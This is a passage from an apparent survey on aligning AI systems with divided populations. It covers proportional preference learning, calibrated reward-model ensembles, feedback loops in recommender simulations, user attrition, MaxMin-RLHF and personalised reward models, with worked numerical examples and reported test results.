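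They require, as an axiom, that α be above zero for every possible population. A second axiom limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. It keeps the probability of the group's favourite below a ceiling that rises linearly with the group's true share and reaches 100% only when the group is the whole population. Reward maximisation and Nash learning violate both axioms.

Random dictatorship, a very simple rule, would satisfy them perfectly. It picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite, so each option's probability equals its share of first choices. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, and lower choices don't affect the result. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the rule can act on a majority's weak preferences while doing much greater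 harm to a minority.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires first choices, and preference datasets usually hold comparisons between two answers. Kim and colleagues show with two small populations that such data can't reveal first choices. In one, a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. In the other, two-thirds rank them A, B, C and one-third rank them C, B, A. Both populations produce identical comparisons, in which A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. Yet B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second, a difference that more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal.

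Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favourite is option i will choose it over any other option, so its share of first choices can't be larger than its worst result:

u(i) = the smallest value of P(i beats j) over all other options j.

Their method gives each option a probability in proportion to this limit:

π(i) = u(i) / Σ u(j).

In the two populations above, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the policy is 50:25:25. In the first population, B and C each get 25% when their true share is 33%. In the second, A gets 50% when its true share is 67%, and C gets 25% when its true share is 33%. The worst-served group gets three-quarters of its share in both cases, and the method doesn't require knowing which population is the real one.

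In general, α is at least 1/Σu, a guarantee that engineers can calculate from the comparisons alone. With only two options, the limits add up to 1, so the shares are exact and a 51:49 population gets a 51:49 policy.

### An example with three options

Suppose 50% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while 30% rank them B, A, C and 20% rank them C, A, B. A's lowest share in a pairwise comparison is 70%, against B. B's lowest is 30%, against A, and C gets 20% against A or B. These limits add up to 1.2, so dividing each by 1.2 gives probabilities of 0.583, 0.25 and 0.167.

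The largest group is already slightly favoured. The 20% who like C best still choose A over B, and the comparisons can't show that A is only their second choice. B and C each get five-sixths of their true share. A bias of this size may be tolerable in a single round of training, though it could matter more if later versions are trained on the model's own outputs.

Kim and colleagues also add a setting, β, that moves the policy towards the majority's choice:

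π(i) ∝ u(i) × exp(β × u(i)).

At β = 0 this is the original rule. As β grows, all the probability moves to the option with the highest limit. The table compares several methods on this example. The row for Xiao and colleagues uses Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reward maximisation, or Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
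| Matching the reward model (Xiao and colleagues) | 58.3% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, β = 0 | 58.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| The same, β = 1 | 68.5% | 19.7% | 11.9% |
| The same, β = 5 | 92.5% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

Matching the reward model gives C only about half its share, because Bradley-Terry rewards reflect how often an answer wins overall, and 80% of people put C last. So a policy can match its reward model perfectly and still underserve a minority with an unusual taste. The rule based on upper limits does better for C but somewhat worse for B.

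Kim and colleagues use an example with two options to prove that no method can meet both the proportionality and majority requirements, whatever data it has. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, a method that always chooses the majority's winner must give A every time. B's probability is then zero, so α is zero.

All these percentages hold only if the assistant samples from its policy. If it always picks the top option instead, A's share rises from 58.3% to 100%, and the training does nothing for people who prefer B or C.

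### Manipulation, and limits of the method

The limits also reduce what a group can gain by lying. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank the options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, so reward maximisation always picks A. But if the 45% falsely put A last, B scores highest and they always get their favourite. Under the proportional rule, B has a probability of 36% if everyone answers honestly, and the same lie raises it to 45%, the group's true share.

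In other cases, a group can get more than its true share by lying. The general ceiling is halfway between that share and 100%, so a group of 20% could in principle reach 60%. The bound for a particular dataset is usually tighter. If the group's share and its limit u are both at most 50%, lying can't bring its favourite above 50%.

The guarantee on proportions weakens when there are many options. Suppose people compare 20 films and every comparison comes out even. With no reason in the data to treat the films differently, the safest policy gives each one 5%. But half the people might rank one film first while the other half rank it last, and that film would then get only a tenth of its 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

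An assistant can word the same answer in many ways, which further complicates learning proportions. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes how near-duplicates distort Bradley-Terry rewards, and the proportional rule has a similar weakness. Suppose answer A in the three-option example comes in two wordings, and each wins half of its comparisons with the other. Each wording then has a limit of 0.5, and the limits for all the answers add up to 1.5. Together the two wordings get 67% of the probability, up from 58%, even though nobody's taste has changed. The shares therefore mean little until someone decides which answers count as the same.

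### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens 1M, drawing 100,000 comparisons from these rankings in each of 50 runs. They measured α and a win rate, which is how often people would prefer the policy's film to one chosen at random. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and compared the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's win rate is measured against its own outputs before this training.

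| Test | Training method | Win rate | Proportionality (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| 20 films | Reward maximisation | 0.778 | 0 |
| 20 films | Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Favourite colour | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Favourite colour | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Instructions, by expertise | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Instructions, by expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
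| Instructions, by style | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| Instructions, by style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

In the film results, the worst-served group saw its favourite almost half as often as its size warranted under the proportional method, while standard training left some groups with nothing. However, the win rate fell by 18 percentage points. The upper limits averaged 0.189 per film, or about 3.8 in total, which on its own would guarantee an α of only about 0.26, so the method did better on real tastes than its worst case. It also reduced the gain from lying. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward maximisation and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β at 1.

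The language-model results are weaker. The colour test used ten questions such as "What is your favorite color?", ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. Training at β = 0 raised α from zero to 0.088, so fans of the worst-served colour still got less than a tenth of their share. α measures only the worst-served of the ten groups, so one badly served colour is enough to lower it.

The other tests used 52,000 general instructions. GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two invented groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. In the expertise test the groups were primary-school pupils and PhD students, and in the style test they wanted friendly or unfriendly replies. Assuming the 20% group was the worse served in both tests, its kind of answer rose only from about 2.6% to 2.9% of outputs in the expertise test. In the style test it rose from about 7.6% to 10%, which is still half of the group's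 share. With β at 1, the method scored slightly below DPO on both tests.

GPT-4.1 also sorted the trained model's answers into groups, and Kim and colleagues think errors in that sorting hid part of the effect. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method can scale, which seems right. The film test supports the theory well, but the language tests used one small model and no human judges, and they give little reason to expect accurate proportions from a large assistant.

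### Using several reward models

A single reward model gives every answer one score, so it can't represent two groups that rank the answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of weighted reward models instead. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the models that score the first one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher. The method does not require the annotators' identities or group memberships.

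Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to achieve an average squared error of ε, however large the population. They also show that engineers can remove models with extreme views without losing much calibration.

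The training procedure builds the set one model at a time. The first model learns from the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Each later model learns from the errors the existing set makes, and the procedure then adjusts all the weights. The procedure needs data that record how annotators split. Many companies keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, which makes a 51:49 split look the same as unanimous agreement.

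The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, three with human judgments and one with scores from other models. They compared each set of models with the best possible single model that predicts 100% preference for one response in every pair. On a 70:30 split, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09 (0.3²). Sets of only two to four models did better than this limit on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six. This limit is fairly easy to beat, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70:30 split through the difference between its scores. The advantage of a set is that each model has its own consistent ranking, which engineers can use to train a separate policy.

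A company could use these policies to show the user a few answers side by side or merge them into one. It could choose the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated. Or it could draw a policy at random according to the weights, which comes closest to proportional preference learning. Halpern and colleagues did not train the separate policies, but they had each reward model rank 100 possible answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed noticeably between models.

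A set of policies can match the preferences on every pair and still get the shares of first choices wrong. In the three-option example, a set with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on the three real rankings is perfectly calibrated, but so is one that puts 70% on A, B, C, 10% on B, A, C and 20% on C, B, A. Drawing policies from the second set would give B 10% of the time, a third of its true share, and no test on pairs of answers would detect the error. Kim and colleagues' rule gives B a 25% share on the same data because it allows for this uncertainty about first choices.

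Asking people for slightly more information would help both methods. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results where two comparisons from each person, or one choice of the best answer out of three, are enough to recover the mix of preferences, given assumptions about how tastes are structured. If there are only three possible answers, each person's choice of the best one is their first choice, so no such assumptions are needed.

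## The case that feedback loops undo fair shares

Re-ranking and proportional training both aim to get the shares right in one version of a system. On the third view, the shares won't stay right, because a skew too small to notice in one round of the feedback loop can add up over many rounds.

Even a perfectly calibrated list can produce such a tilt, because people pay most attention to the top. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this by giving position n a weight of n^−0.8, so the tenth film gets about 16% as much attention as the first. Suppose the 70:30 viewer sees seven romances followed by three action films, and chooses in proportion to these weights. The action films fill 30% of the list but get only 14.6% of the choices. If the viewer's history began with 100 plays,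 about 50 more will lower its action share from 30% to just under 25%. A ten-film list calibrated to that history will soon include only two action films. At the bottom of the list, they get about 9% of the choices, so the action share falls faster.

Weighting the positions, as Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos do, would remove this tilt. The stronger claim is that some tilt always remains and can compound. If each round passes on 110% of the previous round's tilt, a tilt of 1 percentage point grows to 6.7 points in twenty rounds. If each round passes on 90%, it shrinks to about 0.1 points. So the case depends on whether the loop enlarges or shrinks the tilt each round, which researchers have mostly studied with simulated users.

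### Retraining and convergence

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item they haven't had before, weighing how much they expect to enjoy it against its position in the recommended list. The simulation compares six recommenders, including one that recommends at random and an "ideal" one that has access to exactly how much each user would enjoy each item. In one version, the recommenders train once, after 50 rounds, and then run for 50 more. In the other, they retrain in every round after the first ten.

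To measure convergence, the researchers paired each user with the user the recommender identified as most similar. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two people have each chosen 50 items and 10 are the same, the index is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the ideal recommender would produce for the same pair.

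With a single training, the excess overlap rose slightly and then faded. With repeated training, it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, but users' enjoyment did not. Users whose enjoyment fell furthest short of what the ideal recommender would have given them also tended to converge most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users' preferences may not fit the short list of numbers a recommender uses to describe each person. People with minority tastes are likely to be among them, although the simulation shows only that lower enjoyment and convergence are correlated and doesn't establish which causes the other.

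In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times per recommender instead of ten. Their numbers differed somewhat, but the pattern was the same. A coding error or an unlucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, though the rebuilt version shares the original's assumptions about users.

One of those assumptions is that tastes stay fixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change. The user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises interest by a small fixed step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same step. For about half the items the steps were reversed, so clicking reduced interest. For the other items, a user at μ = 0.5 clicks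 62% of the time, so interest rises more often than it falls. At μ = 2 the user clicks 88% of the time, so interest rises faster on average. Below zero the user clicks less than half the time, so interest tends to fall.

The system showed five of 100 items at each step, for 5,000 steps. Four of the five selection methods quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still drifted, but much more slowly. Showing new items continually was the best protection. With a steadily growing catalogue, random choice and two methods that keep exploring all stopped the drift, but two methods that always picked the top items did not.

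Jiang and colleagues prove that such drift occurs under fairly general conditions, but those conditions already include a tendency for strong interests to strengthen and weak ones to weaken. The proof can't show whether real interests behave this way, which is a question for psychology. If they do, a calibrated list could match a person's present taste exactly and still be far from the taste they started with.

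### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real ratings, the MovieLens 1M data. They tried three algorithms. UserKNN bases its recommendations on the 50 users most similar to each person. BPR describes each user and film with 50 numbers and learns to rank the films a person has rated above the ones they haven't. MostPopular gives everyone the most-rated films they have not yet seen. Each of the 20 rounds followed the same steps:

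1. Train the algorithm on 80% of the current ratings.
2. Produce a list of recommendations for every user.
3. Select from each list at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with rank.
4. Estimate the rating the user would give, using that user's usual ratings, the film's average and some random noise.
5. Add the film and its rating to the user's profile, unless it is already there, and start the next round with the enlarged data.

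The researchers also give a short argument that popularity must rise. Let P be the average popularity of the films in the data, counting a film once for each rating. Suppose there are N ratings, the recommended films are more popular than this average by an amount θ, and users add K of them. The new average is

(N × P + K × (P + θ)) / (N + K) = P + K × θ / (N + K).

As long as θ is positive, the average rises in every round, so the next recommendations start from a higher average. With a million ratings, 10,000 additions and a θ of 500, the first round raises the average by about 5.

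The formula proves a rise but not an accelerating one. If θ stays at 500, the increase per round shrinks as the data grow, to about 4.2 in the twentieth round, and the total increase over 20 rounds is about 91. For growth to accelerate, the gap between the recommendations and the data would have to widen, or engineers would have to discard old ratings so that new ones count for more. If θ were zero, which is the aim of calibration on popularity, this argument would give no reason to expect a rise. Mansoury and colleagues expect corrections for popularity to slow the loop but did not test any.

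In the simulation, the average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms, most steeply with BPR. BPR also recommended a fairly wide range of films at first, but that range narrowed over the rounds. The genre mix in users' profiles moved steadily away from where it began.

Mansoury and colleagues then compared the 4,331 men in the data, who gave 75% of the ratings, with the 1,709 women. The KL divergence between the two groups' genre mixes fell sharply with every algorithm. Women's profiles moved towards the whole population's initial genre mix, which men's ratings had dominated, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women also ended up further from their own starting profiles than men did.

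This result comes closest to showing a majority's taste absorbing a minority's, but only the recorded taste changed. The researchers say the changes are in how the system represents people, not in what people like. The simulated users selected films by rank and not by genre, so they could hardly have resisted the change. If a woman who loves musicals gets a list of thrillers, the simulation adds a thriller to her profile.

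Profile length may also explain part of the gap. Women had rated about 144 films each and men about 174, so adding the same number of films changes a woman's profile more. Women are also a demographic group with varied tastes, so the comparison provides little evidence about a preference that only one user in a hundred holds.

### Two years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated users who could ignore the recommender, using Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening records for 366. On each simulated day, users made as many choices as they had in the real data. The adoption rate was the fixed probability that a choice came from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, users chose for themselves from a set of items, of which 40% were popular with everyone, 40% were ones they had often chosen before, and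 20% were random unfamiliar items. Eight recommenders retrained each month for two years, at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches one if it is concentrated on very few. They calculated it for each person and for everyone together.

| What they measured | Amazon | Last.fm |
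|---|---|---|
| Each person's variety after two years, as adoption rises | Little change, or somewhat more variety | Much more variety |
| Each person's variety over time, at any fixed adoption rate | Falls steadily | Falls, then starts to level off |
| Concentration of everyone's consumption, as adoption rises | Mostly increases, from 0.71 to 0.95 in the largest case | Changes little, and not in one direction |
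| Overlap between users, as adoption rises | More than doubles with three recommenders | Increases by 15% at most |

Everyone's consumption becomes less varied over the two years, with all eight recommenders and at a similar pace whatever the adoption rate. The first two rows seem to contradict each other because people who follow recommendations more start with more varied consumption and are still ahead after two years. A snapshot therefore makes it look as if the recommender broadens their choices.

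That includes an adoption rate of zero, where nobody takes any recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulated users mostly choose items that are already popular or that they have often chosen before, which is itself a feedback loop. Some of the decline may also come from how the measure responds as purchase histories get longer. Someone who has bought ten different things once each has a Gini coefficient of zero, and the first repeat purchase raises it.

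The collective results on Amazon are better evidence for the third view, because the recommender makes a difference there. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. In a sample of products, coffee purchases rose 36% when adoption increased from 20% to 80%. Purchases of every other product in the sample fell, with electrical outlets down 86%.

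A skew in a recommender's first round seems to matter a great deal in later ones. SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 concentrated Amazon purchases most sharply. In accuracy tests before the simulation, these three had recommended only about 2% to 7% of the catalogue, while the other five had recommended between 39% and 71%. The skew also seems avoidable, since SGL, the most accurate recommender on the Amazon data, covered 71%.

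Growth in concentration also slowed over time in both datasets, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the system approaches a limit. A limit near 0.95 would still be bad for someone who wants an unpopular product, but the slowdown means we can't assume that concentration will keep growing at the rate of the first few months.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders often include a language model, which can add errors to the feedback loop. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, tested three designs on data about films, books and local businesses. In the first, a language model invents interactions for items nobody has used yet; in the second, it writes profiles of users and items; and in the third, it produces the recommendations itself. The simulation ran for five periods. Each user consumed as many items as in the real data, but by default all of those items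 were recommended.

In the first period, the first two designs recommended items that were more popular than the ones people had chosen. The third design did not, and on some data its recommendations were slightly less popular. This may be partly because it invented items in 4% to 13% of its recommendations, depending on the data. By the fifth period, recommended items were generally more popular than in the first.

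The profiles contain a clearer example of a minority shrinking. About 72% of MovieLens users are men, but the language model's estimate was 85.9% before the loop began and 86.8% after it had run. In this example, the loop added less than one percentage point to an error that was already about 14 points.

Park and colleagues also checked which past item the third design's language model gave the most attention when recommending something new. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system itself had added in an earlier period. The model's internal descriptions of two groups of users also moved apart, from a distance of 3.73 to 9.29 on the film data, although the groups had almost the same genre preferences. The researchers defined these groups by how users clustered in the final period, which makes some increase in distance likely. But the same procedure found little or no separation in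 a conventional recommender, so the grouping method probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

The biases persisted but were generally weaker when only half of the added items were recommendations and the rest were things people had really consumed. The share of users whose most-attended item came from the system fell to between 45% and 65%. On the film data, the third design's recall rose by 24% over the five periods, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% when every added item was a recommendation. Park and colleagues describe the default setting as a stress test. Real users, by contrast, find many things without a recommender's help, and those choices pull the next version of the recommender back towards their actual tastes.

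### When badly served users leave

All the simulations so far keep the same people from start to finish. Real users can quit, and those whom a system serves badly have the most reason to. They then supply no more data, so the next version fits their group even less well. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple rule for each group:

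users next round = users now × retention rate + newcomers.

If the retention rate r stays constant and b newcomers join each round, a group settles at b/(1 − r) users. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a round, and people leave at a rate equal to the system's error rate for their group. A group with 1% errors settles at 100,000 users, and a group with 50% errors settles at 2,000. The second group ends up as about 2% of the user base, even though both groups gain the same number of newcomers.

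In one of their simulations, two groups of this kind start out equal and a single classifier serves both well. By chance, one group ends a round with slightly more data. The next classifier fits that group slightly better, so more of its members stay. After 500 rounds, there is almost no data from the other group.

We can use another of their examples to work out how fast the imbalance grows. Half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, but the system gives everyone the same number, chosen to minimise the average squared distance from what people want. With equal groups, that number is 0. A user at squared distance d stays with probability e^−d, so about 37% of each group stays. Suppose one group is slightly larger. About 37% of its lead carries over because those people stay. The answer also shifts towards the larger group, which makes its members more likely to stay and the other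 group's less likely, and this adds twice that amount to the lead carried over. Each round therefore starts with about 110% of the previous round's lead, so a split of 50.5:49.5 becomes about 53.6:46.4 after twenty rounds.

Retention of 37% is unrealistically low, but the result is nearly the same if people react a tenth as strongly. About 90% then stay each round, and the lead still grows by about 9%. If the system minimises the plain distance instead of its square, it moves all the way to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has any lead, just as reward maximisation does when opinion splits 51:49.

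Proportional preference learning avoids that jump but would not necessarily stop the drift. Suppose newcomers to an assistant always split 70:30 between two tastes, and the assistant gives each kind of answer in exact proportion to its current users. Every month, 5% of each group leaves for unrelated reasons, and another 1% leaves for every 10% of answers that suit the other group. At 70:30, the majority loses 8% of its members a month and the minority loses 12%. The user base eventually settles at about 82:18. These rates are invented, but the mechanism needs only that people with rarer tastes get fewer suitable answers. A company that compared the assistant's outputs with its current users' tastes would find a perfect match throughout, because the comparison would exclude the people who had left.

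Hashimoto and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, using a system that suggests the next word as they type. They trained the system on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They paid 1,000 people to copy ten tweets from one group or the other and say whether they would keep using the system. Ordinary training gave a retention rate of about 0.7 for the minority dialect. Training that concentrates on the examples the model handles worst raised it to 0.85, with a slight drop for the majority. If those rates held in every round, the second system would end up with twice as many minority users as the first, given the same number of newcomers.

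The survey supports the first step of the argument, that people who get worse suggestions are less willing to stay, but it does not establish the rest. Participants typed assigned tweets, nobody quit a service, and the researchers used the survey answers to simulate changes over time. Leaving an assistant that people depend on for work may also be harder than leaving an experimental keyboard.

### How much depends on the set-up

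Most of these simulations have a weakness as evidence about fair shares: they begin with an ordinary recommender that already favours popular items and show the imbalance getting worse. They don't test whether a balanced system becomes unbalanced, which is what someone who has calibrated the first version wants to know. Only Hashimoto and colleagues start from an even position, and their examples give every user the same model. A recommender that adapts to each person has more room to keep a small group satisfied, so the result probably applies less to it than to an assistant with one policy for everyone.

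Results also differ between simulations that look similar. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, simulated users who value an item for its general quality and for how close its genre is to the one they prefer. Recommenders that relied on past behaviour made people more alike, as Chaney and colleagues also found. But the range of genres each person consumed hardly changed, whereas Barlacchi and colleagues found that each person's variety shrank over time.

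The two findings may be compatible. Users in the simulation by Anwar and colleagues can't consume the same item twice, while Barlacchi and colleagues allow repeats and count them as a loss of variety. A person who plays the same three albums all year, one jazz, one metal and one folk, has a wide range by one measure and a narrow one by the other. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and similar systems and found that the studies shared almost no measures, which makes it hard to tell real disagreements from differences in definition.

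Anwar and colleagues also show that a feedback loop doesn't have to narrow what each person consumes. They designed one recommender that lists the most-consumed items within each genre instead of overall. It widened the range of genres each person consumed, but still made people's choices more alike. In a second design, they gave niche items more exposure, with the aim of increasing both the variety within each person's choices and the differences between people.

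Engineers can also change what the next version learns from the log, for instance by correcting for which items the system showed. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, reweighting the data in this way both increased users' enjoyment and reduced convergence. So a loop's effect on a skew depends partly on designers' choices, and it could be above 100% in one product and below it in another. Field tests would have to measure the figure for a real product, because simulations assume the user behaviour that largely determines it. An assistant's loop may work differently from a recommender's, because the assistant's users help decide which of its outputs become training data.

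## The case that proportional shares are the wrong aim

The first three views assume that proportional shares are worth having. The fourth is that they are the wrong target for an assistant. A list of ten films can include seven romances and three action films, but an assistant that gives one answer has to choose, and a user who gets the wrong answer sees no alternatives.

### One answer for a divided population

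Suppose 70% of users want one kind of answer to a question, 30% want another, and neither kind suits the other group at all.

| What the assistant does | Suits majority users | Suits minority users | Suits users overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Samples in proportion, 70:30 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Gives each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
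| Knows what each user wants | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall figures of 70% and 58% are the same as for Steck's 70:30 viewer, but here the gains and losses fall on different people. Sampling in proportion takes 30 points from majority users and gives 30 to minority users, of whom there are fewer than half as many. If the majority's share is m, the overall loss from sampling is (2m − 1)(1 − m), which is at most 12.5 percentage points. At 51:49 it is only about one point, so the objection is weakest in the near-ties that Kim and colleagues use to motivate their method. But a proportional assistant still disappoints about half its users in a near-tie.

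Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that matching a population's shares does not guarantee a suitable answer for any particular user and can hide large errors. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still matches the population by giving A half the time overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

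In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) consider proportional output crucial for simulating a population. A researcher trying out a survey on a model, for example, wants to see the 70:30 split. For a general assistant, however, they ask which population the shares should come from, and note that many open-ended questions have no data on shares.

Some outputs, such as a product's default tone or a summary for a whole team, also have to serve everyone at once. For these, Maura-Rivero and colleagues would give the majority's choice, and sampling would make the result depend on luck. Kim and colleagues showed that majority rule and proportionality are incompatible, so designers have to choose between them.

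The choice depends partly on how one adds up people's welfare. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a single policy for several groups under three different objectives. The utilitarian objective adds up everyone's welfare, the egalitarian objective looks only at whoever has the least, and the Nash objective multiplies everyone's welfare together. Take a user's welfare to be the chance of a suitable answer, and let p be the probability of the majority's answer. The sum is highest at p = 1, and the minimum is highest at p = 0.5. The product depends on

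p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3,

which is highest at p = 0.7. So there is a principled case for proportional sampling even with a single answer, but only for someone who thinks that leaving a group with nothing is bad enough to justify a lower total.

### Raising the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, adopt the egalitarian objective. They argue that one model should honour different groups' preferences without bias towards any of them, so training should maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest:

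maximise over π: the minimum over groups u of [average r_u(y)] − c × KL(π‖π₀).

Here r_u is group u's reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The method doesn't need group labels in advance. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their comparisons, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains the policy in small steps, each time finding the worst-served group and updating the policy in its favour.

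The researchers first tried this on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. In the training data, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This result is good but easy to get, because a review can be both. If the two groups want incompatible answers, as in the table above, the best max-min can do is give each answer half the time.

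A larger test used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users with opposed preferences. As the majority's share of the data grew, a single reward model's accuracy at predicting the minority's choices fell below chance, to 49% at a ratio of 2:1 and 42% at 10:1. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured each group's win rate, which is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. With a single reward trained at 10:1, the minority's win rate was 45% to 46% across three pairs of groups. With MaxMin it was 56% to 60%, and the majority's win rate was no lower than with the single reward.

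The comparison probably overstates MaxMin's advantage, because its reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group. Its advantage for the same groups was only 2 to 8 points over a single reward model trained on an equal split. The test had 50 prompts, so 2 points is roughly one answer.

Later work found that the method does worst for small minorities. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. The method served the minority nearly as well as the majority only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data. The objective doesn't depend on group size, but each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons. In the paper's analysis, the possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a hundredth of the data can have about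 ten times the error.

The remedy is to learn a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons, and then only a short list of weights for each group. A small group that likes brevity and humour can then benefit from the majority's data on both. In tests on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue, win rates rose by up to 20% over MaxMin. A minority whose taste is unlike anyone else's would presumably benefit much less.

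Even with perfect data, max-min can give a tiny group great weight. If the minority in the table shrinks from 30% to 1%, max-min still gives the minority's answer half the time and suits 50% of users overall, while proportional sampling would suit 98%. The result also depends on how designers define the groups. If the minority splits into two groups that want different answers, max-min gives each of the three answers a third of the time, so the majority's answer drops from half the time to a third. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes a related problem in resource allocation, where one person with zero welfare brings the egalitarian objective to zero however well everyone else does. The same is true of the Nash objective.

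Proportion has an advantage over max-min because a group's size limits its influence. Kim and colleagues' rule also caps what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Max-min has no such cap, so a small group can change the policy substantially by exaggerating how badly an answer serves it.

### Adapting to the individual

The last row of the table suggests the obvious alternative of finding out what each user wants. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that pooling everyone's preferences serves minority users worst, and more so as the majority grows. If 70% of users prefer answer A and the other 30% prefer B, the pooled 70% preference for A is 30 points off for the majority and 70 points off for the minority. With a 90:10 split, the errors are 10 and 90 points.

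Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three sets of preference data. One set had eight simulated users, including one who agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A single pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model for each user preserved them. A third method, which combined shared and individual learning, had the best average accuracy but only partly preserved this user's tastes. Choosing a method by average accuracy would therefore have served this user less well than training a separate model for each user.

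Personalisation also helps only where people disagree. Another of the datasets consists of human ratings of summaries. In it, majority votes already matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and most of the methods performed about equally well.

The main difficulty is getting the data. Individual reward models need many comparisons from each person, and a new user has supplied none. Dong and colleagues found that, with 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, a method trained to adapt quickly came close to models trained on 100,000. But the users were simulated and perfectly consistent, and a real user may never supply even 30 explicit comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) still lists scarce feedback and unseen users as the main obstacles to personalised reward models. In Dong and colleagues' tests, borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly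 better than using the pooled model. Borrowing is likely to help people with minority tastes least, since they have fewer similar users to borrow from.

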